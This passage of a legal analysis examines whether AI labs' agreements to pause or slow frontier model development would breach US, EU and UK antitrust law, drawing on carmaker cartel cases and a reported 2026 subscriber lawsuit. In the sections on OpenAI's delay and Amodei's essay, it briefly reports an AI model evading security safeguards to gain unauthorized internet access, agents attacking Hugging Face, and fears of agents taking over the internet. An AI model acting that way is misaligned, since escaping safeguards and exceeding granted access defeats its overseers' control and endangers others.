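The labs' most promising argument is that a pause could preserve customers' trust. If one lab's model helped cause a disaster, frightened customers might abandon every lab. Each lab would then suffer only part of the harm from its own carelessness, and a cautious lab could not protect itself from the carelessness of others. A pause that prevented the disaster would keep those customers in the market, a kind of benefit courts accept under the rule of reason. In *Alston*, the NCAA kept some of its limits because fans valued amateur sport.

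The labs would need evidence, for example that hospitals and banks were putting off purchases until they knew the next models were safe. They would also have to explain why a common test with published scores would not reassure those buyers as well as a pause would. The NCAA made a related argument in *Board of Regents*, that limiting broadcasts protected ticket sales. The Court took this as an admission that live games could not compete with televised ones. A judge might similarly conclude that the labs feared their products could not earn customers' trust through competition.

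A short delay could also be ancillary to joint testing. Suppose two labs give each other's testers three weeks with an unreleased model, and each promises not to release its model until the tests end. Without the promise, one lab could release its model in the second week and advertise that a competitor had tested it, so the other might refuse to take part. The promise covers one model from each lab and lasts only as long as the tests, so a court might well accept it, although the research statute would not protect it. An industry-wide halt is different because it serves no separate project.

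The best policy argument for letting labs agree to slow or pause development is that their models could harm people outside the market. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the victims will not be the lab's customers, and the price those customers pay will not include the harm to the victims, which economists call an externality. Antitrust law treats lower output as bad because buyers lose something worth more to them than it costs to make. If the full cost includes a serious risk to everyone else, lower output could leave society better off.

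Still, the argument would probably fail in court. People who die when a bridge collapses usually have no contract with its engineer either, yet the Court held in *Professional Engineers* that the effect of engineers' work on public safety did not justify an exception. Governments normally deal with externalities through taxes, regulation and liability. A judge who accepted this defense would let competitors decide on their own how much of a dangerous product the public should have.

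### The carmakers who agreed on a date

The closest American precedent for a joint slowdown in innovation is the carmakers' joint program on pollution controls, which they set up after scientists found in the early 1950s that cars were largely to blame for smog. In 1954 a General Motors vice president described the aim as setting aside "the immediate advantages of competitive action," according to Ate Up With Motor's history *Science, Skullduggery, and Bad Faith*. Under a 1955 agreement, the companies shared technical data and patents, and none could announce or offer a new control device unless the others agreed. In 1958 an industry committee privately confirmed a policy of "a single announcement and a uniform adoption date."

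The next year, researchers at General Motors reported that fumes escaping from the engine's crankcase caused much more pollution than anyone had thought. A simple device could feed them back into the engine. General Motors could have put the device on its own cars and advertised it, but it took the idea to the industry committee, and a Cadillac engineer told a colleague to keep it confidential until the joint announcement. The device came with the 1961 models in California and the 1963 models in the rest of the country. Time reported that it cost buyers between $5 and $10, and that the Justice Department claimed the companies could have installed it nationally a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

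The department sued in January 1969, accusing the companies of eliminating competition in developing, manufacturing and installing pollution controls, including the underlying research. The companies denied it, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, which the federal government had encouraged. A grand jury had already investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, the judge recounted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). The companies settled in October 1969 through a consent decree and admitted nothing. Several states and cities wanted an admission that they could use in suits for treble damages, but the judge did not let them join the case.

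The decree originally also barred the companies from sharing confidential information about pollution controls. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed with them not to renew it. A consumer group objected, and the judge set the agreement aside because the department had skipped the required explanation and public comment, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's revised version, *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), was to last five years. It allowed joint research but still forbade the companies to delay installation together or to "restrain individual decisions as to installation dates." Similar terms for AI would let labs study a danger together but require each to choose its own release date.

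A consent decree does not bind other judges, and no court ever decided whether the carmakers had delayed anything. The labs could also point out that the carmakers were accused of delaying a remedy, while a pause would delay the danger so that the remedy could catch up. That is a large moral difference, but both agreements concern when competitors may introduce a new technology. The case also helps explain why judges distrust such agreements, because the carmakers too had presented their cooperation as a public service. A pause could even delay safety improvements, for example if a lab's next model was better than its current one at refusing to help terrorists. (The European Union has punished carmakers for a comparable agreement on emissions technology.)

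More than thirty lawsuits followed, many by states that wanted the companies to fit controls to older cars at their own expense. In the same court's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the judge assumed the companies had agreed to delay but still dismissed the suits. He thought the states were trying to "squeeze a nuisance body into an antitrust form." The Ninth Circuit agreed because the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense," as quoted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

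This does little to protect the labs. Customers who paid more for older models during a pause would have an economic loss, although they might struggle to prove how much better the missing models would have been. Later in 1976, Congress also let state attorneys general seek treble damages for their residents. The court's reasoning also weakens the labs' argument about outsiders, because if dirty air does not count as a harm in antitrust law, it is hard to see why a lower risk of catastrophe should count as a benefit.

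### Four versions of a pause

The most developed proposal for a pause comes from AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published it in 2023. As Felstead describes it, developers or outside evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and similar models, and withholds related research. Other developers are warned and do the same. They resume once someone has analyzed the danger, put precautions in place and shown that the models meet set safety thresholds.

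Alaga and Schuett offered four versions, and Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the labs do | Felstead's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Obey a law that orders them to pause | None |
| Voluntary pausing | Promise nothing, and each decides under public pressure | Little |
| Shared auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, and pauses if any lab's model fails | Serious, but more defensible than a direct pact |
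| Pausing agreement | Sign a contract with one another | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |

This ranking seems right, with some qualifications. The voluntary version is safe only if each lab actually decides for itself, so a warning about a failed model needs the same precautions as a report about a distiller.

Felstead suggests that objective tests, which would leave the shared auditor no discretion over the result, could help the labs argue for the rule of reason. The longer paper also discusses whether the auditor might qualify as a standards organization under the 2004 law, a status that would help the auditor much more than the labs.

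Labs could not count on antitrust immunity if a state law let them decide as a group how long a pause should last and no official reviewed their decision. The Supreme Court has long held that private companies restraining competition under a state's laws are immune only if the state actively supervises them.

In the versions that rely on contracts, the scheme's ban on publishing related research adds another risk, because it closely resembles the carmakers' promise not to publish data without one another's consent. Even under the relaxed 1982 decree, the carmakers had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement to restrict publicity about their pollution-control research.

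OpenAI's charter commits it to a different kind of pause. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist a competitor without that competitor's consent. Under the charter, OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, which could violate Section 1. Until OpenAI negotiates one, a plaintiff has little to challenge.

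### Why the best pause is the easiest to prove

Felstead identifies a paradox in these proposals: the features that make a pause work best (commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating) also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. An example shows why the labs need these features. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for a lab.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
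|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 3 for each | −2 for A, 5 for B |
| **Lab A races** | 5 for A, −2 for B | 0 for each |

Labs A and B would both rather pause together than race together. But A does better by racing whether B pauses (5 instead of 3) or races (0 instead of −2). B faces the same choice, so both race. Now suppose they agree to a penalty of 3 for any lab that races. Each lab then does better by pausing, whether the other pauses (3 instead of 2) or races (−2 instead of −3).

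The penalty works only if someone can detect cheating, so the labs would need to check one another's data centers or send in an inspector. They would also have to define what counts as racing. A plaintiff could then use the contract to prove that the labs had agreed, the definitions to show what they had agreed to, and the penalty to show that they meant it. The inspections might create a separate antitrust problem if each lab learned from them how much computing power its competitors had and when they planned to use it.

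Companies that fix prices face the same choices as labs that agree to pause. Each does better if all keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the rest, so a lasting cartel needs ways to catch and punish cheats. A judge will recognize inspections and penalties in a pause agreement as the same methods. The penalties may also fail, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts and a lab that broke the agreement could refuse to pay.

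Without these features, the labs could rely only on conscious parallelism, which is lawful but fragile because each lab would have to watch the others and hope they did not resume development.

A lab could make its own pause more credible without an agreement with competitors. It could invite an outside evaluator to confirm publicly that it had not begun training, or promise to pay a charity a large sum if it started before a certain date. Neither step would by itself create such an agreement, because no competitor would promise anything in return. These steps would solve only part of the problem in the example, because the other lab would still do better by racing.

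### Anthropic's limit on itself

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two unilateral limits. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January to improve its safety and security measures. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable.

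Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Anthropic's steps voluntary and unilateral. If that is accurate, they do not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, however much they slow Anthropic down, because they do not depend on any other lab and Anthropic can lengthen or drop them without asking anyone. If five labs signed a contract to wait the same 14 days, the effect on each lab's research would be similar, but all five would be exposed to a lawsuit.

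Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, but in his essay he describes them doing so to attract the same recruits and customers. That is competition on safety, which antitrust law has no reason to discourage. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable," which Anthropic's lawyers could quote if a plaintiff claimed the company had agreed with others to halt it.

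Anthropic's wait also shows that a lab may feel it can do little alone. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry, and BNN Bloomberg, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), interpreted Anthropic's shorter wait as a sign of pressure from competition and investors. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving its successor.

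OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. The incident gave OpenAI an obvious reason of its own to delay, which under *Twombly* makes an agreement harder to infer. But on the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. A plaintiff would want to know whether the two companies had discussed their plans beforehand. There could be an innocent explanation, since companies often respond to each other's news within hours and may lawfully campaign for the same legislation. Subscribers had already sued over the labs' earlier statements about slowing down, in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

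## The lawsuit over the labs' 2026 slowdown statements

The first of the public statements behind *Buist v. Anthropic* was *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs later cited a July statement in which executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. That statement appears to be the open letter.

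### Four days in September

On September 12, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also worried, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

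Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Labs in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training, and that some useful coordination between labs is "legally challenging, and will require government support." Huamani reports that Amodei thought the government could stay out of the labs' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

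Three other leaders responded the same day. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. In Levine's account of the complaint, Sam Altman agreed on the "need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators, as the plan's first step required. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and linked it to an industry standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

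On September 14, Altman wrote that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be." He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

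### What the subscribers allege

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to those products nationwide. Their only claim, under Section 1, is that the four competitors agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

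Stan found that every fact in the complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They present this as a strength, arguing that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." They also allege that representatives of the companies had met regularly in a working group since July, but they do not seem to know what the group discussed.

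The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety, and the plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger. Acknowledging the danger does not weaken their case, because under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States, even a real safety concern does not entitle competitors to suppress competition.

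The plaintiffs had served all four companies by October 3, according to Levine. OpenAI had to respond by October 14 and the others by October 15, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins had scheduled a first conference for December 23. No report published by early December appears to mention a motion to dismiss, an answer or a ruling. The companies may have obtained more time, which plaintiffs in large cases often grant. None of the four had commented when the Associated Press reported on the suit the day after the plaintiffs filed it.

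### Whether the companies agreed to anything

The plaintiffs have to show what the Supreme Court has called a conscious commitment to a common scheme. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptances. But a person can agree with an opinion without agreeing to do anything. Musk's reply contains no promise. Altman promised only to let in outside evaluators, which a lab can do while training models as fast as it likes.

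The essay is also hard to read as an offer, because Amodei did not name a model, a date or a rate of progress. If Google had trained its next model at full speed the following week, it would not have broken any specific term. He also wrote that the riskier kinds of coordination would need government support, which suggests that he was proposing a future arrangement.

But companies can form an illegal agreement without settling such details. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the judge in this case, wrote in 1965 that "a knowing wink can mean more than words." The plaintiffs can also use the companies' own description of their incentives. If each lab feels pressure not to slow down alone, slowing down makes sense for it only if it expects the others to slow down too, and courts treat such conduct as evidence of an agreement. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give labs time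 for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." That phrase helps the plaintiffs, though the rest of the sentence is about keeping America's lead in AI.

The plaintiffs also argue that the request for a waiver in Amodei's essay shows the companies knew coordination might be illegal, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway. This reading is possible, but it depends on what Altman meant to start. According to Huamani, he was talking about "the work of providing this confidence," right after welcoming consistent safety requirements. This most naturally means that OpenAI would begin work on safety assurance, which could be as harmless as a common test. His remark that progress should be slower helps the plaintiffs much more, but he did not say that he had arranged a slowdown with anyone.

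Lehane's confirmation is potentially the most damaging evidence because it concerns private talks between competitors. The talks were probably lawful if the labs compared ways to give evaluators access, but the plaintiffs might have a strong case if the labs discussed how long to wait before training the next generation of models. The complaint does not specify what they discussed, and competitors do not break the law just by meeting. In *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by guitar buyers, even though the manufacturers had attended the same trade meetings and adopted similar pricing policies.

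The plaintiffs have a better precedent in a case against airlines. In 2015, passengers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered. Much of their evidence was public remarks by executives who praised "capacity discipline" across the industry. A federal judge in Washington refused to dismiss the case in 2016, and American and Southwest later settled for a total of $60 million. So public statements about output can support a claim. But the passengers also had years of flight schedules in which the airlines had held back capacity, while the AI subscribers sued six days after the essay.

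SpaceXAI has the best chance of getting out of the case. The private talks that Lehane confirmed involved only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the public evidence against SpaceXAI is mostly Musk's short post. If that post were enough, an executive could be found to have joined a conspiracy just for praising a competitor's essay.

The essay looks more like an invitation to collude than an agreement, and an invitation would be for the FTC to challenge, not subscribers. Even the FTC's theory would not fit perfectly, because Valassis and U-Haul had hinted to a particular competitor about prices, while Amodei was openly asking for the government's help.

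### Whether anything slowed down

The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product when they sued, because a model takes months to develop. But they say it had already changed each company's incentives to invest and to release new models.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids the agreement itself, and the Supreme Court held in *Nash v. United States* (1913) that prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone acted on it. The Justice Department could therefore bring a case over a pact to slow down before any lab slowed down. But without a slowdown, the plaintiffs lack useful evidence that a pact exists, and they must also show that the pact injured them.

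The plaintiffs could now try to add the training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic to their complaint, as evidence that the labs are carrying out the alleged pact. OpenAI can answer that it had a security incident to deal with. Anthropic's delay is a little harder to explain, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an industry-wide slowdown two months earlier. But a company that believes what Amodei wrote would have a reason to delay even without a deal.

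### Whether subscribers have lost anything

To recover damages, private plaintiffs must show an injury to their "business or property." The Supreme Court decided in *Reiter v. Sonotone* (1979) that consumers who overpay for a product have suffered such an injury. The injury must also result from the loss of competition, not just from something the defendants did. If four labs agree to hold back better models, their customers' loss comes from reduced competition. Subscribers are therefore suitable plaintiffs in principle, unlike the states that sued the carmakers over smog.

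According to Levine, the subscribers say they are paying the same price for less, because a subscription buys access to a company's best models and to the improvements it keeps making. They call their loss a quality-adjusted overcharge.

Suppose an illegal agreement delays a new model from January to April, and subscribers on a $20 plan would have valued the better model at an extra $2 a month. Each subscriber loses $6. If 10 million people have the plan, they lose $60 million in total, and the labs could owe $180 million because antitrust law triples damages.

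The $2 and the three months would be hard to prove. An expert would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement, though even developers are often surprised by what a new model can do. The expert would also have to exclude any delay that a lab would have chosen on its own. Courts tolerate some guesswork about the *amount* of damages, since otherwise a defendant could benefit from uncertainty it had created. They are stricter about whether the plaintiff suffered any loss at all. On September 18 the subscribers had little evidence of a loss. Most people who pay monthly would not have received a bill since the essay came out.

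The request for an injunction is stronger because it requires only a threatened loss. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the threat was real and fairly imminent, and a vague plan to slow down at some point might not be enough. An injunction might do little for them, because a judge could forbid the labs to agree on a pace but could not sensibly order Anthropic to train its next model by March. Each lab would remain free to slow down by itself.

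The companies may also be able to shrink the case by excluding some subscribers. Federal law mostly limits damages to people who bought directly from a company that broke the law. In 2019 the Supreme Court treated iPhone owners who bought apps through Apple's store as Apple's direct customers, so a lab might argue that people who subscribed through a phone's app store bought from the store's owner rather than from the lab.

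OpenAI could also try to invoke its consumer terms, which have generally required users to settle disputes in arbitration instead of joining class actions. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in another suit by ChatGPT users, Microsoft failed to force the dispute into arbitration but persuaded the judge to dismiss the antitrust claim. Those users had accused Microsoft of making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud. That claim concerned a supplier's terms with its customer, so the ruling is a weak guide to a case about coordination between competitors.

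### What the labs may ask the government for

Companies may lobby together even for laws that would reduce competition. Lawyers call this protection the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases.

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance trucking. The firm made some of its material look like the work of independent groups. The campaign helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued and lost. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to seek government action together, even if they want to hurt a rival. It reasoned that the government needs to hear what people want and that people have a constitutional right to petition it.

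*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying of executive officials. A miners' union and large coal companies had asked the Secretary of Labor to make companies that sold coal to a federal power agency pay a higher minimum wage, which smaller producers would struggle to pay. The Court held that they could ask for this together. But it did not protect an alleged private agreement between the union and the large companies to impose high wages on the smaller ones.

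The doctrine clearly covers the July letter's appeal to the government and Amodei's request for a waiver. It also covers Amodei's November proposal for legislation and the companies' approach to Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, which Law360 reported. It would apply even if the labs hoped new rules would burden smaller developers. The plaintiffs told the Associated Press that they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

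An exception applies to sham petitions, where companies use the petitioning process itself to harm a competitor and do not care about the result. For example, railroads might file baseless objections to every trucker's license application just to cause delay. Judges apply this exception narrowly when the petition is a lawsuit. A California court recently dismissed antitrust claims about telecommunications companies' efforts to enforce their contracts through litigation. According to A&O Shearman's *California District Court Grants Motion To Dismiss Antitrust Counterclaims Against Telecommunications Companies*, such claims need specific facts showing that the litigation was objectively baseless. The labs' request for a waiver is not a sham, since they evidently want one.

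More importantly, the doctrine does not protect what companies agree to do while they wait for the government to act. Suppose the four labs meet to draft a bill that would make everyone wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The doctrine lets them argue about whether 60 days is too long and tell Congress that they all support the bill. But if they then agree to follow the rule until Congress votes, they have a private agreement about how fast to develop their products. That agreement would be unprotected even if it matched the bill word for word, or if the labs meant it to show Congress that the rule was workable. The defense lawyers who refused court appointments until the city raised their pay also wanted a new law, and the Court still condemned their boycott.

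*Noerr-Pennington* probably protects Amodei's appeals to the government but not everything in the September exchange. A statement that the labs should coordinate with government support is mostly lobbying, but a commitment between labs to coordinate without that support would not be. The plaintiffs therefore emphasize Altman's remark about not waiting.

In a footnote in *Pennington*, the Court said a trial judge may admit protected lobbying as evidence of the purpose of other conduct, if it is relevant and not unfairly prejudicial. The subscribers could therefore try to use the waiver request to show a jury what the companies thought about their private talks. A judge might hesitate to allow this, because companies would be less willing to ask for permission if the request could later be used against them.

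### What a ruling would decide

On the public evidence, a judge would probably dismiss the first version of the complaint, or at least its claim for damages. Cousins, as a magistrate judge, could make that decision only if both sides consented. Otherwise a district judge would take over the case.

A dismissal for failing to show an agreement would mean only that these statements alone do not amount to one. It would not decide whether labs may agree to slow down. Judges usually give plaintiffs at least one chance to revise a complaint, and these plaintiffs could now add Anthropic's delay. If the judge instead found that they had sued too early, the court would not have decided whether there was an agreement, and subscribers could sue again once they had evidence of a delayed product. Because the court has not certified a class, a loss would bind only the four people who sued. The Justice Department,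 the states and other subscribers could still bring their own cases.

If the judge let the case continue, it would mean only that the plaintiffs' account was plausible enough for discovery, not that the companies had broken the law. The plaintiffs' lawyers would immediately ask for the working group's emails and notes, which could turn a weak case into a strong one or show that the group had spent its time on evaluators and test methods.

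A lawsuit can survive a motion to dismiss and still fail before trial, as one against Delta and AirTran over baggage fees did. In October 2008, AirTran's chief executive told financial analysts that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but did not want to do so before Delta. Within weeks Delta introduced a fee, and AirTran followed a week later. Passengers sued, and in 2010 a judge in Atlanta found their claim plausible enough to proceed. After years of discovery, he ruled for the airlines in 2017 without a trial.

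An early ruling might also leave open whether an agreement to slow AI for safety is illegal per se, which is the most important question for joint pauses. A judge can postpone that decision until after discovery, and the companies could settle first, as Apple and Google did in the no-poach case. In the meantime, the labs' lawyers may well advise against discussing training schedules in the working group.

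## How European and British law differ

An antitrust exemption from Congress would not protect AI labs in Europe. In the 1980s the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined American wood pulp producers for fixing prices in Europe. The producers pointed out that US law exempted their export association from antitrust. In 1988 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that American law allowed the association's arrangements but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both laws.

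European law applied because the producers had carried out their agreement by selling in Europe. In a 2017 judgment about Intel, the court accepted that EU law can also apply to conduct with immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU. Britain adopted a similar test in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to European customers and employ researchers in London, so a pact they signed in San Francisco could break EU and British law too. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can each fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

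### What Article 101 forbids and what it excuses

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's counterpart to Section 1, forbids agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment." The treaty therefore explicitly lists limits on technical development, whereas an American judge would first have to decide whether a pause in training is an output restriction.

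If an agreement restricts competition "by object," the Commission does not have to prove that it had any effect. This resembles the American per se rule, but the judge first looks at the agreement's content, aims and context. As in the United States, the labs could argue that judges have too little experience with safety pauses. *Antitrust in Labour Markets* (Aresu, Erharter and Renner-Loquenz, 2024), a policy brief by Commission staff, quotes a judgment that calls for "sufficiently reliable and robust experience" before a court finds a restriction by object. But it also quotes a later judgment, under which the Commission need not have condemned the same type of agreement before.

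The bigger difference from American law is Article 101(3), which can exempt even an agreement that restricts competition by object, if the companies prove that it meets all four of the article's conditions. For example, the five leading labs would have to prove this to get an exemption for an agreement not to train more capable models for six months.

1. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. The labs could say that the time would produce better safety methods.
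2. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. This is harder, because the Commission generally counts only benefits in the market where the harm occurs, and much of the benefit of a pause would go to people who never buy AI.
3. The restriction must be indispensable. The labs would have to explain why common tests, with each lab free to act on the results, would not achieve as much.
4. The agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. The labs could answer that they would still compete on price and service, but they would have stopped competing to build better models.

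A pause does the most good if every leading lab joins, but that also removes the most competition and so makes the fourth condition hardest to meet. Two labs pausing alone could meet it more easily, but the others would overtake them.

EU law also has a public-interest defense, which American courts refused to the engineers who said that competitive bidding was dangerous. In 2002 the Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid lawyers from partnering with accountants, because the rule could reasonably be thought necessary for the profession to work properly. Labs would like to rely on that case, but the court confirmed in 2026 that the defense is not available for restrictions by object. The labs would therefore have to show that their pause is not a restriction by object before a judge would consider the defense.

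### The carmakers who agreed not to compete on cleaner exhaust

The Commission has punished one agreement that limited technical development without any price fixing or market sharing. Many diesel cars inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Injecting more can clean the exhaust better, but the driver has to refill the tank sooner or the maker has to find room for a bigger one.

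From June 2009 to October 2014, BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, discussed this technology at regular meetings. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, and reached a common understanding of average consumption. Those numbers determine how much cleaning a car can do. For example, a 16-liter tank that has to last 16,000 kilometers allows an average of at most one liter per 1,000 kilometers.

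According to EACCNY's *EU Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition*, a reprint of the Commission's July 2021 announcement, the carmakers had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required and colluded to avoid competing on it. In *Commission sends Statement of Objections to BMW, Daimler and VW* (2019), the European Commission's announcement of the initial charges, its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, described the suspected deal as one "not to improve their products, not to compete on quality."

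The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission took 20% off the fines because it had never before treated collusion on technical development alone as a cartel. AI labs could hardly expect the same discount, since the carmakers' case has already served as a warning.

The Commission did not decide whether the cars met EU emission standards, and it found no sign that the companies had coordinated on the devices some carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests. Companies can therefore obey every safety regulation and still break competition law by agreeing to do no better than the regulations require. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* points out that it would not help them to show they never carried out the agreement.

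The carmakers acknowledged their part in the cartel, unlike the American automakers who settled a similar case in 1969. Customers who sue in national courts can use the Commission's decision as binding proof. But because the carmakers settled with the Commission, no court reviewed its reasoning about technical development.

### Safety floors and safety ceilings

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent the carmakers a letter (European Commission, *Car Emissions*, 2021) listing eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to take action against. The letter is unusually useful to engineers at competing companies who want to know what they may discuss, though it is not a formal decision. Six of the eight kinds of cooperation have rough equivalents in AI.

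| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object | A similar step for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote minimum quality requirements for parts | Each company could demand more | A minimum standard for protecting model weights |
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up for its own cars | A shared tool for running safety tests |
| Focused joint research on liquid systems | Each could develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one way of detecting deception |
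| Standardized the opening of the tank | Any bottle or pump would fit, with no apparent effect on cleaning | A common format for incident reports |
| Discussed how to supply AdBlue | They could share demand data only as anonymous totals | Combined statistics on attacks |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | A joint proposal for testing rules |

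Most of these steps left each company free to do better than the others. Suppose five labs agree that every model they release will refuse at least 95% of a set of requests for help with biological weapons. Any of them could still reach 99.9% and advertise it, so they would continue to compete on safety above the agreed minimum.

Suppose the labs agree that none of them will spend more than two weeks on safety tests before a release. They might all like this, since a careful competitor makes the others look bad and testing delays revenue. But the agreement limits safety, and it closely resembles what the carmakers did.

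A joint limit on how capable models may become is also a ceiling, but the labs would be holding back something they thought dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back something that would have made the air cleaner. Article 101's reference to technical development covers both, and the Court of Justice has repeatedly said that legitimate aims are not decisive. The difference should matter more under Article 101(3), since the labs could at least point to a serious benefit.

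Calling an agreement a minimum safety standard would not protect it from antitrust law. If the labs set the required score so high that no model could reach it for a year, the agreement would stop releases as effectively as a signed pause.

### The EU's guidance on sustainability standards

In 2023 the Commission published guidance that could serve as a model for safety floors. It covers sustainability standards, such as an agreement between food producers to use less packaging, and says that a standard is unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets six conditions:

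- The process is transparent, and every interested competitor can take part.
- Companies that don't want to adopt the standard don't have to.
- Companies that adopt it can go further.
- They exchange no sensitive information beyond what the standard needs.
- Companies that stayed out at first can adopt it later on the same terms.
- Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants have no more than 20% of any affected market.

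The guidance lets participants bind one another to the standard, with monitoring. A cautious American lawyer would not advise going that far for a safety test. A binding standard would keep a participating lab from dropping the test when its own model looked dangerous. The leading labs would probably have more than 20% of the market, so they would have to show that the standard did not significantly raise prices or make models worse.

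The guidance has limits as a model. It defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, but its drafters did not have AI catastrophes in mind, and labs could not be sure it covers them. It does not bind the courts. It would not protect a capability ceiling, because participants must stay free to compete. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* warns that companies may not use a sustainability agreement as cover for a cartel.

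If a standard does restrict competition, the guidance lets companies count some benefits to society, provided that the beneficiaries overlap substantially with the customers in the market. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air. Labs could argue that their subscribers would also be among the victims of a pandemic, but they would still have to show that the subscribers' own share of the benefit made up for what they lost from the restriction.

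Britain went further than the EU on climate agreements. The CMA's 2023 guidance lets companies justify an agreement by counting its climate benefits to everyone in the country, not just to their customers. The CMA will also discuss a planned agreement informally, and does not expect to act against companies that follow its advice. A similar rule for AI safety would address the objection that a pause mostly helps people outside the market, but the CMA would have to treat catastrophic risk from AI as it treats climate change.

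### Hiring pacts in the EU

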